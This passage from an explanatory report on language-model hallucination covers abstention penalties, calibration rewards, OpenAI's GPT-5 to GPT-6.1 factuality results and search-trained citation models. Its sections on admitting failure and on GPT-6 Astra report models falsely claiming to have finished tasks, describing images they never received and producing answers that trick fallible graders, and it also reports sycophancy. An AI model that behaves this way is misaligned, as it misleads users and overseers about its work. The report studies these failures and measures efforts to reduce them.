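which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, set this fraction equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.) Other penalties change the decision:

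| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Average score with a 60% chance | Average score with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school exams have used, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Schulman had also already suggested using reinforcement learning to teach models when to answer. The new proposals in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* are to state the penalty in the question and to do this in established benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests.

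Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, although at a penalty of 0 the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

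The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer evidently doesn't make it good at estimating its chance of being right.

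### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the same values, so the average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is again 2p − 1, which is more than the 0 for abstaining only when p is above one half. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

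Both kinds of models were trained with GRPO. The example used to explain o3's guessing had eight attempts, with four abstentions, three wrong guesses and one right guess. A right-or-wrong reward favoured the guesses. With TruthRL's reward, the average reward is −0.25 and each abstention gets an advantage of +0.38. The advantages sum to −1.5 for the guesses and +1.5 for the abstentions, exactly reversing the sums under the right-or-wrong reward.

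If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal, while TruthRL's reward favours abstaining. By Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only when it has more right answers than wrong ones, which is the one-half threshold again, though they describe one right answer as enough.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested it on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The model abstained on the rest:

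| Test | Before training, right / wrong | Right-or-wrong reward, right / wrong | TruthRL, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, from memory | 40 / 45 | 43 / 57 | 39 / 16 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 44 / 49 | 47 / 53 | 44 / 31 |
| HotpotQA, from memory | 34 / 54 | 40 / 60 | 33 / 19 |
| MuSiQue, from memory | 11 / 65 | 16 / 84 | 8 / 16 |
| CRAG, with documents | 49 / 44 | 60 / 40 | 57 / 19 |
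| Natural Questions, with documents | 45 / 51 | 60 / 41 | 54 / 25 |
| HotpotQA, with documents | 45 / 49 | 63 / 37 | 52 / 15 |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 13 / 73 | 26 / 74 | 15 / 16 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers on every test, and models trained with it almost never abstained. When answering without documents, models trained with TruthRL gave on average 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. That is a loss of about 0.13 right answers for each wrong answer avoided, compared with about 0.27 when the models were given documents. R-Tuning's abstaining version lost between 0.4 and 1.0 in its own tests, which used different models and questions.

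When answering MuSiQue questions from memory, TruthRL's model attempted about a quarter of them and got only a third of those attempts right. Under the rule it was trained on, it should have declined many more, so it had not fully learned the threshold for answering.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. If abstaining earns a, answering pays only when 2p − 1 is greater than a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. The results, here for Llama with documents, follow this prediction:

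| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers concluded that a reward of 0 works best, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that version was trained to maximize. If they had subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, the version with a reward of 0.5 would have scored higher.

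Penalizing wrong answers also makes grading mistakes more harmful. When simple rules graded the answers instead of a language model, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and abstained on nearly all the others. Judging by its score, it got none right. This is probably because strict rules reject correct answers with unexpected wording, so the model seldom received credit for answering and learned to abstain.

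Online training seems to matter too. Wei and colleagues built their own version of R-Tuning, which taught Llama to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. Answering from memory, this model got 20% right and 34% wrong on average, while TruthRL's model got 31% right and 21% wrong. On GSM8K, a school math test not used in training, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of problems. TruthRL's model abstained on under 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training. A fixed list of unknown questions goes out of date as the model improves, whereas GRPO keeps drawing new attempts from the current model.

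### Rewarding honest confidence

TruthRL fixes one threshold for every user during training. A model that states how confident it is would let each user choose a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is also common in weather forecasting. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

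If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.16 when the model states those chances accurately. Claiming 90% confidence in the first reduces its average reward to 0.27.

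Rewarding calibration alone would not have this effect, because a model could get a perfect calibration score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. RLCR gives such an answer a reward of 0, less than the average reward for an honest attempt with some chance of being right. Replacing the Brier score with its usual alternative, the logarithm of the probability, would remove this protection. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would then get 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would get a higher reward.

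Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model either on HotpotQA questions, from some of which they had removed the relevant paragraphs, or on math problems. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, the latter in percentage points:

| Training → test | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 40%, 53 | 63%, 37 | 62%, 3 |
| HotpotQA → six other tests | 53%, 40 | 54%, 46 | 56%, 21 |
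| Math → math | 56%, 39 | 73%, 26 | 73%, 10 |
| Math → five other tests | 48%, 45 | 53%, 49 | 51%, 25 |

Accuracy barely differed between the two rewards, as the formula predicts. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, while the confidence of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward distinguished them no better than chance.

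Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the other model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to only 34, while RLCR's model had an error of 9 without the instruction. A separate model trained to judge the answers did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other tests, but this approach required running two models.

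The model's confidence scores were much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions. An error of 21 points is too large for a strict cut-off, such as showing users only answers with over 90% confidence. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. RLCR also always produces an answer, so it prevents a false statement only if the user, or software acting for the user, heeds a low score.

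### Objections to penalizing guesses

No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous, so they consider a penalty of 1 better than no penalty but not right everywhere. Stating the threshold in the prompt solves the problem in a test, but ordinary users seldom state one, so the developer still has to choose a default. A model that learned to be cautious under one instruction may also lose that caution without it, as happened to the models Wang and colleagues trained to recognize unanswerable questions.

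The right default also depends on what users will tolerate. From memory, TruthRL's Llama model declined to answer about 48% of questions on average. Those questions are harder than most that people ask, so an assistant would decline less often in ordinary use, but users could still find it unhelpful. OpenAI's trainers preferred answers that looked comprehensive, and customers may well share that preference. A developer that penalizes guesses could lose them to a competitor whose model always answers. New leaderboard scoring rules would improve the cautious developer's standing among experts, but they wouldn't change what customers like.

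*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions ways to abstain without refusing outright, such as hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question. For example, a model could say that a birthday is in autumn without naming a day. TruthRL's three-way reward gives no special credit for this kind of partial answer.

A more basic limit is that penalising wrong answers gives the model no new knowledge. Without documents, TruthRL's Llama model answered 32.1% of questions correctly before training and 31.0% after. With documents, its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, because it had more to learn from. The penalty is still needed when a model can search, because a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

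A penalty also works only if the model has some sign that it may be wrong. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists and found many errors that lack of knowledge can't explain. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered separate questions about both relevant facts correctly in 76% of cases, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Across all models, at most 5.5% of errors occurred when the model got both facts wrong. In a follow-up test with Llama-3.1-8B, standard measures of uncertainty ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53% to 58% of the time (chance is 50%).

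Hu and colleagues were testing their own theory, that a familiar association overrides a condition in the question, and did not study abstention or missing knowledge. Their results don't contradict the argument about guessing, but a model that is confidently wrong in this way would probably answer even if wrong answers were penalized. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt helped far more, reducing the highest error rate from 37% to 3.4% and eliminating errors in six of the eight model settings.

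## OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after o3, which hallucinated more than its predecessor. GPT-5 included GPT-5-main, which answered quickly, GPT-5-thinking, which reasoned first, and a router that chose between them for each message. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5-main with GPT-4o, GPT-5-thinking with o3, and GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini. In each pair, the newer model made fewer factual errors.

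One of OpenAI's aims in training GPT-5 was to reduce these errors. ChatGPT can browse the web by default, but many requests from developers' software don't use search. OpenAI therefore trained the models both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory.

### Grading ordinary conversations

OpenAI's broadest test used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing available. A language model with web access picked out the claims in each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported how far two rates fell: the share of claims with any error, and the share of responses with at least one major error. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* gives the rates for claims, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gives those for responses:

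| Comparison | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5-main | 12.9% → 9.6% (26% lower) | 20.6% → 11.6% (44% lower) |
| o3 → GPT-5-thinking | 12.7% → 4.5% (65% lower) | 22% → 4.8% (78% lower) |

(The Algorithmic Bridge pairs its rates with the reductions of 26% and 65%, but they match only the reductions for responses.)

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. The 75% is hard to interpret because the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as wrong, so a person who marked every claim as true would have agreed with it on at least 87% of an ordinary sample. Perhaps the sample had unusually many doubtful claims. The comparisons between models are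 more reliable than the rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient with one model will usually be the same with the other.

OpenAI also tested long answers, using questions from LongFact and requests for biographies from FActScore. o3 graded each answer by listing its relevant claims and checking them in groups of ten with a browsing tool. GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models being tested could browse. Using o3 as the grader probably didn't exaggerate the gap, since o3 is more likely to miss its own errors than another model's.

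The error rates depended heavily on the subject. In OpenAI's chart of the results without browsing, the seven models' rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on broad concepts, but from 3.7% to 37.7% on biographies. References were harder still. Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* cites a researcher, Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled 39% of its citations, half as many as GPT-4o.

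### The small models learned to abstain

SimpleQA, with its hard questions and short answers, shows a different kind of change. OpenAI ran it without web access and gave the shares of right and wrong answers, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
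| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

(The figures for o3 and o4-mini differ slightly from those at their launch, probably because OpenAI tested later versions.)

GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right ones. It lost 0.04 right answers for each wrong answer it avoided, about as low a rate as Binary RAR's on PopQA. More knowledge can't explain the improvement, because the model didn't get more questions right. It declined about half of the questions, so this comparison is the best evidence in the card that post-training reduced errors.

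The larger models changed much less. GPT-5-thinking abstained on only 5% of questions, and 42% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it probably answered many questions that it was more likely to get wrong than right.

GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained much more often than o4-mini, which almost never did, even though the two models knew about equally little. Something other than knowledge must therefore explain the difference, most likely their training. OpenAI didn't explain why the larger GPT-5 models abstained so much less than GPT-5-thinking-mini.

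### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI gave more detail about how it trained GPT-5-thinking not to misreport its own work. o3's responses had sometimes included false claims about finishing tasks or taking actions. OpenAI's explanation was that reinforcement learning can train a model to produce overconfident answers or answers that trick a fallible grader, since an answer that gets past the grader earns a high reward.

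OpenAI gave GPT-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, the search tool was switched off or returned error codes. A third group lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about.

OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations. It also used AbstentionBench, an outside test of questions that a model should decline because they are unclear, badly posed or unanswerable:

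| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI classifies these false reports as deception, but many also fit the usual definition of hallucination. For example, a model that describes a chart it never received has made up the chart's contents, whatever the reason.

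The gains were largest where the test resembled the training. The rate fell by 78 points on the missing-image test, which closely matches one of the training scenarios. On AbstentionBench, GPT-5-thinking improved by only 9 points and still failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions that called for it. The model seems to have learned to detect missing files and broken tools much better than unanswerable questions.

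OpenAI also trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, which can make a model endorse a user's mistake even when it could answer correctly. In May 2025, OpenAI had explained why it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too sycophantic. For GPT-5, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5-main and 0.040 for GPT-5-thinking. In early trials of GPT-5-main with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI didn't measure how many false statements this prevented.

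### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI updated GPT-5 several times over the following year. One of its employees wrote that performance had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5 on an internal test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast version of the model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts.

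That percentage alone doesn't show how reliable the answers are, because a fall from 20 false claims to 9.5 and a fall from 2 to 0.95 are both reductions of 52.5%. If it refers to the number of false claims, the length of the answers matters too. If the new model's answers contained 30% fewer claims, for example, the share of false claims would have fallen by only about 32%, and shorter answers would account for the rest.

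Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark but a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer, not among all its answers.

Both findings can be true. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

wrong answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

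so a model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more, even if it guesses just as readily. The accuracies in this example are invented, and no answer is partially correct:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 45% | 80% | 44% | 11% | 1 |
| Newer model | 55% | 86% | 39% | 6% | 16 |
| Cautious rival | 45% | 40% | 22% | 33% | 23 |

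The newer model has a higher hallucination rate than the older one but gives fewer wrong answers. Its developer could correctly report an improvement, even though the rival gives far fewer wrong answers. With these numbers, the rival is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the credit for a right one.

The tests also measure different things, since OpenAI's internal test used prompts from ChatGPT, while AA-Omniscience tests recall of obscure facts without search. The 86% does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 guessed more than earlier models. The same calculation gives 89% for GPT-5-thinking on OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, though the questions and instructions were different.

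### An employee's defence

The OpenAI employee, who admitted to being biased, was responding to criticism of the AA-Omniscience result in an online discussion. The employee argued, among other things, that the test doesn't allow search, whereas OpenAI trains its models to search in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and in its service for developers. This is a good reason not to apply the 86% to ordinary ChatGPT use. The result is still relevant, though, because OpenAI had itself noted that many developers' requests don't use browsing.

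The employee also objected that the test gives no credit to a model that hedges by saying it isn't sure of its answer. A hedged wrong answer does less harm than a confident one if the reader notices the warning. But AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, so a model that gives a hedged answer has not followed the instruction. The employee also gave no figures on whether GPT-5.5 hedges more often when it is wrong.

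A similar complaint was that a model may score better by asking a clarifying question, even if it is just as likely to hallucinate once the user replies. This is a weakness of any test that ends after one response, although a question asking for a single well-defined fact should seldom need clarification.

The weakest argument was that people should verify anything important whenever the error rate is above 1%, whether it is 30% or 70%. That is sensible advice, but people don't check everything, so more errors will get past them at 70% than at 30%. When a model abstains, readers also know to look for another source. The employee conceded that Anthropic had done better on the test and hoped that OpenAI would catch up.

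### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6 Astra followed in September as a more capable flagship.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a factuality test on conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were greatest at settings that allow very little reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later the same month, also improved on their predecessors.

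OpenAI warned that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The selection can also favour new models because it concentrates on earlier models' mistakes, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on flagged answers.

Astra also reported its own work more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests at the highest reasoning setting and without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour.

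OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark appears among the alignment tests, and these may well be rates at which the models misdescribed their own capabilities, rather than rates of factual error. The announcement also says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio between the two scores. If the two results are the same, the 4.2% is weak evidence about Astra's knowledge of the world.

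### GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents factuality as one of its main improvements. The company used an internal benchmark of prompts that tend to induce errors. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reports the results at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The older model's rate at maximum effort follows from the reported drop of 18 points:

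| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 69% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% | about 81% |

GPT-6.1 Terra made fewer errors at low effort than GPT-5.6 Terra did at maximum effort, so the improvement does not depend on giving the new model more time. Extra reasoning still reduced the error rate, by more than half in GPT-5.6 Terra and by about three-quarters in GPT-6.1 Terra, so longer reasoning does not always lead to more false claims.

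According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, a Russian report on the release, OpenAI considered the 4.3% nearly equal to the results of Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra's 4.2% is so close to that figure that the "internal hallucination benchmark" could be this set of error-inducing prompts after all. OpenAI's brief descriptions fit either interpretation.

Terra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience changed even more, falling from 88% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 38% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The newer model almost certainly learned to decline many questions that its predecessor would have guessed at, because better knowledge alone is very unlikely to produce such a fall. Suppose the older model got 40% of the questions right. It would have answered 88% of the remaining 60% wrongly, or about 53% of all questions, and abstained on 7%. If the newer model abstained just as rarely, it would have to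 get about 88% of the questions right to reach a rate of 38%.

The fall also gives some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. OpenAI's internal error rate and the outside hallucination rate both improved in the same model, so the two measures don't necessarily conflict. But the result suggests that GPT-5.5's readiness to guess was not simply a consequence of how the test works, and that OpenAI could have changed it.

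### What OpenAI discloses about the training

OpenAI has described the aims of this work more fully than its methods. For GPT-5, it disclosed that it aimed to improve browsing and reduce errors from memory, that it rewarded the model for admitting failure, and that it used a sycophancy score. It did not explain how it reduced errors from memory. The improvement could have come from a fact-checker that scored answers, examples of abstaining, a penalty for wrong answers, or a combination of these.

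The penalty is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI researchers recommended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* a month after GPT-5's release. Such a penalty should produce abstentions like those of GPT-5-thinking-mini and GPT-6.1 Terra. But fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, can have a similar effect, so the results don't show which method OpenAI used.

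OpenAI credited Astra's alignment gains to changes throughout training, from what went into the pretraining data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. It gave examples of the model learning to apply OpenAI's rules of conduct and resist malicious instructions, but it didn't link any particular change to the drop in factual errors. Larger or better pretraining could account for part of that drop, because a model that has learned more facts gets fewer questions it can't answer.

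The factuality results for GPT-5 and Astra compare finished models from different generations, whereas OpenAI's 2023 comparison tested GPT-4 against its own base model. The newer models make fewer errors on OpenAI's tests, but these results can't show how much of the improvement came from post-training.

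## Models trained to search the web and cite sources

A model that looks up a fact does not need to have learned it, and a citation lets the reader check the answer. OpenAI taught a version of GPT-3 to search the web in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and later trained GPT-5 to browse effectively. Search has made invented sources much rarer, but it has done less to stop models from attaching false claims to real sources.

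### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

At each step, the model reads a short summary that includes the question and part of the current page. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of the earlier steps. The software also saves each quoted passage with the page's title. When the model ends the search or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer.

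GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so people provided about 6,000 demonstrations using a graphical version of the browser. SFT trained the model to imitate their searches. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. Each answer came with quoted passages, so labelers could check whether the passages supported the answer instead of researching the subject themselves.

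The best model answered each question 64 times, with a separate search each time, and the reward model picked one answer. Labelers preferred the chosen answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods gave little further benefit.

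Nakano and colleagues suggested that repeated attempts help because the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate what it found. If each search had a 10% chance of finding the right page, 64 independent searches would have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. The reward model would still have to score the right answer above the others.

Labelers preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50%, so training on comparisons probably helped. After the researchers removed the citations, other labelers preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

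These figures measure overall preference, not truthfulness. The researchers didn't measure hallucination directly because labelers found subtle cases hard to spot. They reported that WebGPT's hallucinations were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, not wild fabrications.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT beat GPT-3 at every model size, although the two were graded differently, WebGPT by people and GPT-3 by an automatic grader. Some of WebGPT's errors came from poor sources. For example, when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

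Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to trust them too much. The training also rewarded the model for choosing references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly reflect the evidence.

### GopherCite and its exact quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model reads long extracts from the results. It then writes a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. While it writes the quotation, the software allows only text that matches the page exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation, but it can still pick one that doesn't prove the claim.

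Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons. Its input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect whether the surrounding text changed the quotation's meaning.

The best versions gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of a set from the Reddit forum. The human-collected reference answers to the factual questions, which came with supporting paragraphs, scored 83.5%. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the margins of error are 6 to 7 points.

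Training helped more than access to search alone. On the Reddit questions, the original model scored 42% when the researchers put search results in its prompt and used text matching to select the evidence. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the model scored 46% with one answer per question and 67% when the reward model chose the best of 16. As with WebGPT, much of the gain came from choosing among several answers.

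The reward model also made abstention possible. If the chosen answer scored below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of questions, about 90% of its attempted answers to the factual questions were good, as were about 80% on the Reddit set. As shares of all questions, the results were roughly:

| Questions | Good answers, before → after | Bad answers, before → after | Abstained | Good answers lost per bad answer avoided |
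|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 80% → 63% | 20% → 7% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Reddit | 67% → 56% | 33% → 14% | 30% | 0.6 |

The reward model's scores were useful, since abstaining at random on 30% of the factual questions would have lost 24 good answers per 100 questions and avoided only 6 bad ones. But most of the answers were already good, so abstaining still meant losing many good answers. On the factual questions, abstaining is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good.

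A supported answer can also be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, about the same as the original model's 21%. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Few pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote its evidence has trouble supporting the true answer. When asked about the myth that people use only part of their brains, GopherCite found a page debunking it and answered correctly.

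WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on the same test. One likely reason is that WebGPT's labelers had instructions to favour trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite's system passed along whatever Google returned. The two teams also graded answers differently.

### Rewarding the result of a search

Human demonstrations are expensive, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that methods based on them are difficult to scale. It adds that newer methods teach models to search by rewarding only the outcome. *Search-R1* (2025) lets a model search in the middle of its reasoning. The model writes a query between special markers, software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues. It can search again if the results leave something out. *ReSearch* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to search in a similar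 way, without example reasoning steps to imitate.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can teach it to search, even if nobody labels any search as useful. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an obscure question. It searches in four of them and gets three right, then relies on memory in the other four and gets one right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the attempts that used search and −2 for those that didn't, so training makes the model more likely to search.

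The same process can improve the model's search queries, because queries that lead to the right page earn more reward on average. *Search-R1* achieved average relative gains of 41% and 20% with two language models over standard systems that retrieve documents for the model. All the systems used the same search method, training data and pretrained models, so the gain came from how the model learned to use search.

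A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether the citations support it. A model would get full credit if it remembered the right answer and cited an irrelevant page, or if it misread a page and was right by luck.

### HalluHard

Search makes short factual questions much easier for models. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with web search, compared with 55% in OpenAI's test without it. About 3% of the benchmark's entries may be wrong, so SimpleQA can hardly measure further progress with search.

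*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of longer answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

To limit costs, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the three fields that require citations. They sampled up to five claims from every response, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field. An automated judge searched the web, opened the full texts, including PDFs, and made two checks:

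- **Reference:** does the cited source exist, and did the model cite it correctly?
- **Content:** does the source support the claim?

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so a true claim with the wrong source counts too. For coding, Fan and colleagues scored all 200 conversations. The judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it found an error in the installation steps, imports or function calls.

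Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The best OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-thinking, went from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search helped much more in some fields than in others:

| Field | Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (share of claims) | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions (share of claims) | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
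| Medical guidelines (share of claims) | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding (share of responses) | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |

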